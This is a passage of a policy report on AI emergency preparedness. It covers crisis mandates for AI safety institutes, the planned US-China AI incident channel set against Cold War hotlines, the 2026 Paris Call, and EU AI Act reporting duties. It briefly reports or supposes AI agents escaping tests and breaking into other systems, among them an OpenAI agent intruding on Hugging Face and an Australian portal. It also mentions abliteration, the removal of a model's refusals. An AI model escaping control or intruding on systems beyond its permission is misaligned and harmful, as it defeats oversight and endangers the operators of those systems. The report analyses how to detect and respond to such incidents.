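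The Grok case gives little support to the first half of this plan. The images were public and major governments responded within days, so they would have learned little from a faster exchange of data. They lacked the power to make xAI change the product everywhere, which only the second half of the plan addresses. But a minimum acceptable to every signatory might be very low. The case for rapid notice is much stronger when only the developer knows about a failure.

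The trigger also needs work. Because it depends on harm abroad, it would cover minor complaints about popular chatbots and might miss a model that escaped without doing damage. Unless the 24 to 48 hours start when somebody first learns of the problem, a slow assessment could delay the warning, as it can under the health regulations.

The Chatham House proposal by Wilkinson and colleagues starts with domestic powers. Governments would give the institutes "formal crisis-response mandates", fund them, and define trigger conditions in advance. Once a condition was met, certain powers would take effect automatically, such as demanding data quickly or temporarily restricting a system. Courts would limit these powers, and the government would have to be open about using them.

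Chatham House proposes international rapid-response teams of technical experts, most likely hosted by the network. The teams would diagnose the threat, try to stop it from getting worse and help governments coordinate, much as WHO's experts do in an outbreak and computer emergency teams do after a cyberattack. Chatham House would begin with allied countries that already share intelligence. The teams would therefore be easier to set up than Just Security's network, which includes China from the start, but they would have less information.

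### Access, candour and China

One objection to giving an institute emergency powers is that it could lose access to models. Most institutes can test unreleased models only because developers let them. In April 2026, the British institute was the only government body outside the US to which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview for safety testing. Anthropic did not give it to the European Commission, which enforces an AI law. This single case cannot show that the Commission's legal powers were the reason. Money and skill may explain the choice just as well, since the British institute has £360 million in government funding, while The Star puts the American institute's 2026 budget at about $10 million. Whatever the reason, Anthropic decided who tested its model and could choose a different institute next time.

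Chatham House cites the same access as a reason for the mandates. A government could try to keep both the access and the mandates by having the institute diagnose the problem and a regulator issue the orders. It could also legally require developers to report emergencies, so that warnings no longer depended on goodwill. Developers might still hold back from voluntary tests if they thought the results would go straight to the regulator.

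Even a duty only to pass on warnings could make companies cautious, because a warning given to one institute would then reach ten. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International*, argues that the British and American institutes should share some categories of information with the network, withhold others and judge the rest case by case. An emergency rule could likewise require members to send the warning and the protective steps at once, but not the details that would help an attacker or a competitor.

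An emergency role could also make the members less candid with one another. In the joint tests they published their own translation errors, faulty tools and disagreements about what counted as safe. They could do so because little depended on the scores. If a score could lead to a product being shut down, the developer's host country would have reason to dispute the method instead of helping to improve it. This is a better argument for keeping the joint tests separate from emergency decisions than for having no emergency system. A duty desk that only authenticates and forwards messages, as the IAEA's does for nuclear accidents, would not have to grade models.

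China's absence is harder to work around because it leaves the network with no direct source of information about one of the two main places where an emergency could begin. Just Security proposes adding the China AI Development and Safety Network, which it treats as the Chinese counterpart. IAPS raised the possibility of Chinese membership and of a tiered network. CSIS, writing about expansion in general, worried that a larger group would be slower and less united, and suggested requiring new members to show enough expertise to contribute. China, which has its own institute, would have little trouble meeting that requirement.

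The main obstacle is political. The US says it takes part partly to counter authoritarian influence, which is hard to reconcile with inviting China. Wilkinson and colleagues write that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights. Exchanging emergency contacts would require much less than such inspections, and far less than the US and the Soviet Union accepted when they signed the nuclear conventions in 1986. The US has since announced a direct channel with China for AI incidents, but the network's other nine members would benefit only if the US passed the warnings on.

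## The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The US and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a direct channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The channel would connect the two countries that dominate frontier AI, which the network of institutes cannot do while China remains outside it. Each government has published only about one sentence on the channel, and it is unclear whether the channel is working yet.

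### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their officials should discuss AI risks. The officials met in Geneva for a day in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round before Biden left office. But in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

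Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived the talks in Beijing in May 2026 by agreeing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first of its kind under Trump.

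On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials during trade talks in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry described the discussion as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

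Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On its last day, 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing the dialogue and the channel, and the Chinese government published its own version the next day.

### Two versions of one agreement

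*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the White House and Chinese government texts side by side, and they are almost identical. Both describe a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and an agreement to "establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" the dialogue and would meet again "by" November, while the Chinese government wrote that they "agree on the establishment" of it and would meet "in" November.

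The two governments also use different names for the technology. The White House calls it "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term, and said that both sides had agreed to use it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference may be only stylistic, but neither government has defined its term, so an official who did not want to report a fault in an ordinary chatbot could argue that it was not a "super intelligence" incident.

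The procedure still seemed unsettled a week later. Bessent said in an interview that he planned to propose a notification process and thought China would agree (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). He said the earlier talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents, and cyber or biological threats from people outside government.

Bessent gave his fullest account in a speech in New York on 10 November, saying that both governments had agreed to set up a direct line on which each could warn the other of a serious incident. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported him as saying "we also expect" to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That exchange was therefore an American expectation, and China's published summary does not mention it.

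Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), contains one sentence from Xi on AI, in which he called for the two countries to coordinate more closely, guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It says Trump asked for more cooperation on farm goods, energy and super intelligence, and it mentions neither the incident channel nor a separate session of the dialogue. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the leaders' positions that day as further apart.

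The next day, Bessent said that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as ruling out autonomy for "major military actions". Unlike the Lima commitment on nuclear weapons, this agreement does not appear in the Chinese account. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

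The table sets out what the governments have made public about the channel and the exchange of testing methods.

| Question | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Who convenes? | The Treasury led for the US, through the trade talks | Which offices will run the channel, and who answers at night |
| Who notifies whom? | Either government can alert the other | Whether it must, and whether companies must first tell their government |
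| What triggers a notice? | A "serious" incident involving the sender's own models | What "serious" means, and whether near misses count |
| How fast? | Bessent spoke of prompt warnings | Any deadline |
| Who stays outside? | Every other state | Whether either side would pass a warning on |
| What if a state keeps quiet? | Nothing | Any procedure or penalty |
| Will they exchange testing methods? | The US expects to | Whether China has agreed, and whether any exchange has begun |

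Bessent gave no start date for the channel in his November speech, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, and the reports from Shenzhen do not include one either. The leaders did agree in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), and they expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

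### The line between Washington and Moscow

Several commentators have compared the new channel to the Cold War hotline, which the US and the Soviet Union set up after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. During the crisis, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Partly to save time, Khrushchev used Moscow radio to announce his final decision to withdraw the missiles.

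In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum promising to keep a direct line between them working continuously, each on its own territory, and to deliver any message promptly to their head of government. Each side wrote in its own language over a teleprinter link, so translators had time to work and nobody had to interpret a leader's tone of voice. Operators tested the line every hour and kept a radio link in reserve in case someone cut the cable.

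The hotline's first serious test came on 5 June 1967, when the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent a message after war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, later recalled learning that morning that the line ended at the Pentagon, and having it extended to the White House. Hourly tests had shown that the machines worked, but had not shown that a message could reach the president quickly.

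Three days later, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that American aircraft were on their way only to investigate. Soviet ships were watching the American fleet, and their crews might otherwise have mistaken the flights for the start of an intervention. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president.

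Leaders could still send false messages over the hotline. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter used it to protest. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, which Carter publicly called false.

### A duty to warn

The 1963 memorandum set up a direct line between the United States and the Soviet Union but did not require them to use it. They added that duty in September 1971, in an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each must notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate one of its nuclear weapons and could create a risk of war. It must also do everything it can to make the weapon harmless.

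The agreement also covers mistaken perceptions. A government must send a notice if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if somebody seems to be interfering with those systems, where this could create a risk of war. Each side must also announce in advance any missile test that will extend beyond its territory towards the other. The agreement doesn't provide for inspections or penalties.

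The phrase "risk of war" left a lot to each government's judgement. In November 1979, test data got into the live computers of the American warning system, which falsely showed a large Soviet attack. Officers recognised the mistake within minutes. The press soon found out, and Brezhnev complained to Carter that such errors were extremely dangerous. The Americans could argue that the danger had passed too quickly to count as a risk of war, while a Soviet leader could see the incident as a near miss that concerned him directly.

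In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals, staffed around the clock, to exchange routine notices about missile launches and arms control. Because officials sent standard messages often, they did not have to learn the procedure during a crisis.

### Calls that China did not answer

The US and China have had a hotline between their presidents since 1998. In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the US said was a mistake. President Bill Clinton tried to call Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take the call for about a week. In April 2001, after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a Chinese official with authority.

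The US and Chinese defence ministries agreed on a telephone link in 2008 and in 2015 added rules for using it in a crisis, but neither step guaranteed an answer. In 2021, the American official Kurt Campbell complained that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. China suspended several military talks in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives. In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the US, and the Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the defence ministers. China refused, saying that the US had not created the right atmosphere.

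These failures have political rather than technical causes. The Soviet Union kept answering the US even while arming the other side in several wars. After coming close to nuclear war in 1962, each superpower wanted the other to be able to reach it when relations were at their worst. Chinese leaders, by contrast, have often treated military contact as a benefit of good relations that they can withdraw when the US offends them. Some Chinese strategists also suspect that a dependable crisis line would encourage the US to take more risks near China's coast.

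Organisation also mattered. The 1963 memorandum required each government to deliver messages to its leader, whereas a Chinese duty officer may not dare to respond to an American general until the party leadership has decided what to say. The leadership takes longest to decide when the event is unexpected. There have been too few crises to tell which cause mattered most, and perhaps no wording would have persuaded Jiang to pick up the phone in 1999.

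The AI channel has one advantage over the military lines, because China can discuss a runaway model without accepting American patrols near its coast. It may also have a familiar weakness, since Bessent negotiated it alongside tariffs and farm purchases, and either government could suspend it during a trade dispute. In a mildly encouraging early sign, Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety after the US Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

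### Choosing what to report

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* summarises an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by Christopher LaRoche, who worries that a technical failure could look like an attack. He argues that the two countries lack both shared criteria for when to send a notice and a common understanding of how to respond to one. The criteria could be adapted from the wording of the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents. Each side would report any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained action by one of its AI systems that the other might take for an attack.

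Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and starts probing a Chinese bank's computers. The bank's defenders see a skilled intrusion from American IP addresses. If the company tells its government within the hour, an American official can tell a Chinese counterpart that no one ordered the intrusion, and explain which addresses to block and when the company expects to regain control. The Chinese side can then defend the bank without having to decide whether to retaliate.

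This trigger would miss some serious incidents. The theft of a model's weights might go unnoticed for months, and a model that helped somebody make a pathogen would not look like an attack by a state. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva security institute GCSP, gives a longer list that includes the theft of weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failures of biological safeguards and significant loss of control. But the list also includes "behaviors outside intended limits", which could describe thousands of minor faults. The article proposes that companies report within about 72 hours, and a government that waited for such a report could not warn anyone about an attack in progress.

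Some dangerous mistakes may not involve a misbehaving model. In spring 2026, the US nearly intercepted a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report, written partly with AI, wrongly suggested that it was carrying material for nuclear weapons. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely, according to sources cited in TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). This probably would not have counted as an incident under the public description of the channel.

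American and Chinese security experts have proposed a separate military hotline for AI, but neither government has publicly endorsed the idea. The two militaries agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The published sentence about the memorandum does not mention AI.

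### Why two states might go first

Supporters of starting with the US and China can point out that an emergency involving a frontier model is most likely to begin with a developer in one of those countries. Two governments can also agree on a procedure more easily than a hundred. According to the GCSP article, aviation, nuclear and health rules all grew from narrow, practical measures while the great powers kept competing in other areas.

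A warning line also does not require either state to open its laboratories, slow its developers or accept the other's safety tests. The recipient does not need to verify that the sender reports everything, because even an occasional warning is better than none. Trump can therefore support a channel while opposing global regulation. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) similarly saw value in the summit's working groups, which could stop disputes from escalating even though the summit produced no breakthrough.

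A state can also abandon a small commitment with few consequences, which weakens this argument. The Geneva talks were also a small step, and they produced no progress for two years.

### What a warning gives away

A useful warning may contain secrets. If a model escaped through an unknown flaw in common server software, a full report would reveal to a rival what the model can do and how to exploit the flaw before anyone has repaired it. Reporting the theft of a model's weights might start a race to find the stolen copy. Bessent has described a case in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. A Chinese official who reported such a leak would tell the US where to look for the data.

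Each side also knows that the other hopes to learn from these talks. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argued in July that a dialogue would give the US insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may help win support in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible.

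The usual reply is that a government can send a warning without explaining how the system works. The 1971 agreement required governments to report a dangerous weapon but did not require them to describe its design. An AI notice could likewise give the addresses involved, the behaviour to block, whether a person is directing the system and what the sender is doing to stop it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal no sensitive details.

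Incident reporting through the channel works best when the model has already reached the other country, because defenders there would see much of the evidence anyway. It works worst for a near miss inside a laboratory, where a report would reveal a great deal and the sender loses nothing by staying silent. The first version of the channel would probably have to leave out most near misses, even though the other side might learn the most from them.

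### Whether to believe it

The recipient of a warning might think it is a trick. A government that had launched a cyberattack could use the channel to claim that an AI agent had done it by accident. A government could also exaggerate a danger to persuade its rival to slow down. Trump has dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media have called similar warnings from Anthropic's chief executive fearmongering meant to help the US. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators said Washington wanted the September talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage.

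A warning is easier to believe if the recipient can check part of it. Soviet sailors could see whether Johnson's aircraft attacked anyone. Chinese engineers could check whether traffic was coming from the addresses in an American notice, and whether it stopped when the Americans said it would. They could not check whether someone had ordered the operation, so these checks would give only partial assurance. A record of accurate notices would also help, which is a reason to send routine messages about exercises and tests as well as emergency warnings.

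A notice can help even if the recipient doubts it, because the recipient loses little by blocking the addresses and waiting before retaliating. The greater danger is that a false reassurance persuades the recipient to lower its defences while an attack continues. Officials could reduce that danger by agreeing in advance that a notice never obliges the recipient to stop defending itself.

### The states left out

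An alert between Washington and Beijing would not reach anyone else. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal in June 2026, the US would have had no reason to tell China. Bessent worries that people anywhere can import powerful Chinese open-weight models that lack safeguards. A dangerous flaw in one of these models could therefore matter more to Brazil or Kenya than to the US.

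George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, quoted by TechSpot, called the notification mechanism a precedent that other countries may follow. Cold War history gives this some support. France and Britain set up their own hotlines to Moscow in 1966 and 1967, and signed agreements with the Soviet Union on nuclear weapon accidents in 1976 and 1977. But both were nuclear powers, and most countries had no general right to be warned of a foreign nuclear accident until the 1986 convention.

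The US and China could shorten that wait by forwarding warnings, as Kosygin did for Egypt. Each could promise to alert any third country whose systems appeared to be at risk, unless doing so would help the attacker. This would not require a new organisation or China's admission to the network of institutes, but both governments would have to accept that secrets they shared with each other might soon reach many other governments.

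## The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration that supports shared alerts about AI incidents. Most of these governments would not be informed through the US-China channel. The developers promise to be able to shut down their models. The signatories agree that warnings between governments would be useful, but go little further.

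President Emmanuel Macron hosted the talks on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. About fifty people took part, many of them by video, according to the Élysée's *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix* (2026). The participants included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, the president of Microsoft, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

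### Who signed

The first official list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), names six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

Nine companies appear on both lists: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, is on the first list but not the second, which includes no explanation. Four research and policy groups also signed, including LawZero, the organisation of Yoshua Bengio, who signed the Venice statement two years earlier. Others can still sign the declaration.

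Neither the US nor China signed, although Bessent had joined the talks. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Google and Meta did not sign either. Neither list includes Elon Musk's xAI or any Chinese developer. At a UN meeting in July, a Costa Rican official said that American institutions had produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The US and China therefore have jurisdiction over the makers of nearly nine in ten of these models.

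Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, names the main absentees but does not report their reasons. The White House opposes global governance of AI, according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026). That may explain the US absence, although the Call does not create a global regulator.

American companies could sign the Paris Call without their government, which a treaty between states would not have allowed. As a result, two of the leading developers are part of an arrangement that the US government has stayed out of.

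### A common framework for testing

The first of the Call's three commitments is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would include shared technical standards and test methods, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The signatories have not yet written it, and they set no deadline.

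The signatories also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. The repository "could" hold test protocols, risk assessments and the results of stress tests. A standard format would make it easier for governments to check each other's results. But the findings that matter most in an emergency, such as how much a model helps with a biological weapon, are also the most sensitive, so signatories could withhold them.

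The signatories only "recognize" that the international network of AI safety institutes can help make test methods and results comparable. Four of the network's ten members have signed the Call: Canada, France, Japan and the UK. The other six, including the US, have not promised to publish anything under it.

### Responsibility and shutdown

In the second commitment, which concerns who is responsible for safety, all signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This is the strongest language in the declaration, but it requires little where no authority has set a standard. Several of the companies are American, and the US government has not signed. Authorities elsewhere could still set standards for models offered in their own markets.

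Developers make three further promises:

- to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks
- to support evaluation by qualified outsiders, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices
- to put in place fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down "model operations within their control", including during training and internal use

Companies can keep the promise on outside evaluation without changing much. The shutdown promise is more demanding because it covers unreleased models. A promise limited to released products would not have covered the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test.

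The phrase "within their control" excludes some of the worst cases, such as stolen models, copies on rented servers abroad and open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Developers "acknowledge" the related danger of abliteration (altering a model's weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests), but they do not promise any particular action against it.

The Call also does not say when a developer must use its shutdown mechanism. A company could build one, see a model behave dangerously, and keep the model running without violating its commitment.

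On internal governance, developers "recognize" the importance of continuous risk management, real-time monitoring and reporting lines that protect their researchers. They commit only to "working on" a clear structure with independent oversight. Governments recognise that laws should clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders. Like the 1986 nuclear assistance convention, the Call does not settle who is accountable.

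### Sharing alerts

The third commitment is the closest to an emergency preparedness agreement. Policymakers, researchers and developers say they are committed to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", and call the deployment of rapid alert systems "essential". They want these systems to build on existing arrangements, including those for cybersecurity. Cybersecurity arrangements are a practical choice for dealing with an escaped agent, since cyber agencies already handle intrusions, but they are less suited to a case in which a model has helped somebody make a pathogen.

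The next sentence is weaker, because the signatories only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones. They also see value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", so they have not yet agreed that they need one.

Macron wrote on X that everyone at the talks had made commitments on three priorities, including better sharing of alerts after serious incidents. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reported more cautiously that the participants had "agreed on the need" to share alerts more effectively, which is closer to the declaration's wording.

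The passage is still useful for its scope. It covers warnings from companies to governments, between governments and between companies about serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". The last phrase could include a near miss, which the OECD's definition of an incident would exclude.

However, a company could still keep such an event to itself. Suppose one signatory's agent broke into another's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Both companies have now signed a text that favours telling each other about it but does not require it. The text sets no deadline beyond "timely", names no contact points and does not say who decides whether an incident is serious. Some signatories have legal duties to report incidents to regulators, but this text does not create them.

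The commitment to whistleblowers is firmer. Governments commit to offering secure and confidential channels for employees and others with reasonable grounds to raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. These channels could matter a great deal when a model fails inside a laboratory, because the developer's staff may be the only people who know. They would help less in the first hours of an emergency, since employees would probably need time to decide to go around their employer.

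### The meetings behind the Call

The declaration credits several earlier efforts with laying the groundwork for cooperation. Two are the Hiroshima process, through which the G7 group of wealthy democracies produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, and the safety commitments companies made at the Seoul summit. The other three, all from 2026, are a G7 meeting on AI at Evian in France, the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", and a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September. The declaration does not attribute any rule on incidents or alerts to these three.

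France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and brought in Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. None of these five countries appears on the Paris lists.

Leaders from more than twenty countries issued the Call for Control on 21 September. They asked for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI systems, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported. France was not among the first signatories, but seven weeks later it hosted its own declaration. By the following day, fewer than half as many states had signed the French declaration.

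The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is much broader. The General Assembly created it to bring all 193 member states together with companies and researchers, and it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. At its safety session, recorded in *Thematic discussion 3*, the Costa Rican co-chair argued that the world needs a common way to prove that countries are applying AI principles, rather than more principles. She proposed a modest starting point, to be in place before the next session: shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, multilingual testing and incident reports that different countries' systems can exchange.

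This is still a proposal. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told the same session that the dialogue was not a top-down platform and did not aim to merge national rules into one model. The dialogue's next session is due in New York in May 2027.

A speaker from the technology company Infosys said that his company had used AI to match the requirements of different rulebooks and found that the same term could have different meanings. Under one international standard, transparency means that a model must be explainable, while under the EU's AI Act it means keeping evidence such as system logs. Countries could also interpret "serious incident" differently, so one might report an event that its neighbour would only record. A Japanese adviser was more encouraging, saying that a comparison of the Hiroshima code with a Southeast Asian framework had found far more common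 ground than gaps.

### Compared with the Venice list

The table compares the Call with the five measures from Venice.

| Venice measure | What the Paris Call contains | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Model registration | Nothing | Absent |
| Disclosure | Developers will disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, but the text does not say to whom | Commitment |
| Incident reporting | Signatories see value in common categories and timely sharing | General commitment, with the details only recognised |
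| Tripwires | Developers will have shutdown mechanisms, but no agreed sign obliges them to act | Absent |
| Contingency plans | Signatories want alert systems that support "collective responses", but assign no roles | Aim only |

The Call is stronger on what companies should do than on what states should do for one another, whereas the Venice scientists put more emphasis on states. The Call refers to national authorities as if they already existed, and it does not create the international body through which the scientists wanted to connect them.

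The missing register also weakens the promise of disclosure, because a government may not notice that a developer has kept quiet about a model.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Call as companies, which gives it one advantage over the Venice statement. A promise to be able to halt training runs means more from a company that conducts them.

### Whether the Call has any force

Stanciuc reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth, and also points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. Nichols found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how well they could work without the US and China.

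The text supports these criticisms. It contains no penalties, no complaints procedure and no review at which signatories must account for what they have done. The French and Dutch governments' versions list verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version leaves it out. None of the three commitments explains how anyone would verify a developer's claims.

Macron defends the Call by arguing that safety depends on the people who build AI and those who govern it acting together. The declaration says that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. On this view, a voluntary text that major developers will sign is more useful than a strict one they would reject. The Call also gives journalists, employees and legislators a written promise to cite against a company that cannot shut down its own model.

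The lack of penalties is the less serious weakness. The nuclear conventions and the health regulations have no penalties either, but they give states a duty to notify and an office to contact. The Paris signatories could add a duty to notify and a contact list without agreeing on any sanction. Until they do, a government that hears of an escaped model has no more obligation to call its neighbours than it had before the Call.

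CeSIA's complaint is more convincing when applied to the shutdown promise. Without a shared limit, each company decides for itself, under commercial pressure, when a model has become too dangerous to run.

### From Paris to the G20

The declaration sets no date for another meeting and makes nobody responsible for follow-up. The UK has the most definite plans for continuing the work. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reported that he wanted common global principles and standards, partly to strengthen preparedness. He repeated this aim at Macron's meeting, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026).

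Few details are available so far. In UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an opposition member asked whether the priorities would include protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled threats. Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore replied on 27 November that the government would publish its full priorities after the G20 summit in Miami, due in December.

Three days later, Burnham proposed a Manchester Compact with four guardrails. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists them as human intervention when AI goes wrong, disclosure of risks and reporting of incidents, independent safety checks, and safeguards against misuse. No other government has to accept them, and Burnham is still seeking support. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to set out standards for discussion before the Miami meeting.

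The four guardrails overlap heavily with the Paris text, so the main gain would come from the G20's membership, which includes both the US and China. However, of the nine Paris states, only Canada, France, Japan and the UK are G20 members in their own right. Norway and Bahrain have no seat even through a regional union.

The Burnham government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Getting the G20 to accept a similar deadline for AI incidents would be much harder, because the group works by consensus and any large member could block it. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, describes a plan that must reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies in very little time.

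## What the laws of the EU, US states and China already require

A common minimum negotiated at the G20 or elsewhere could build on existing laws. The EU, California and China already require developers to give the authorities some information about advanced AI, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. But apart from a few limited rules inside the EU, none of these laws obliges an authority to warn another country.

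### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced models available. The Act as adopted presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, about half of Belfield's figure for GPT-4.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 52*. The Commission should hear about many models while they are still in training. This is the closest existing rule to the model registration that the Venice scientists wanted. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also add a model to the group on its own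 initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and it must keep a public list of these models.

Developers of listed models must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". These duties have applied since August 2025. The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act did not postpone them, as the law firm Steptoe noted.

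The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and other developers must show it in some other way. The Code sets these deadlines for a first report:

| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
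| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or self-copying of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company has twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack, probably because a cyberattack is more likely to still be spreading. The clock starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. This makes it harder for a company to delay a report by prolonging its investigation, which governments can do under the health regulations.

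The first report covers the harm, the chain of events, the company's response and its recommendations to the authorities. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days after that. The nuclear accident convention has a similar sequence but requires the first notice "forthwith".

The Code does not require companies to report near misses separately. Data on them appear only as supporting evidence in a report about a more serious incident.

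The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, run its own tests on a model, restrict the model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers don't extend to a copy running in an American data centre.

### A separate rule for high-risk systems

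Article 73 of the same Act contains another duty to report serious incidents, which covers "high-risk AI systems". These are products for sensitive purposes such as recruitment or medical care, whatever the size of the model inside them. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) treated the two duties as separate and excluded general-purpose models.

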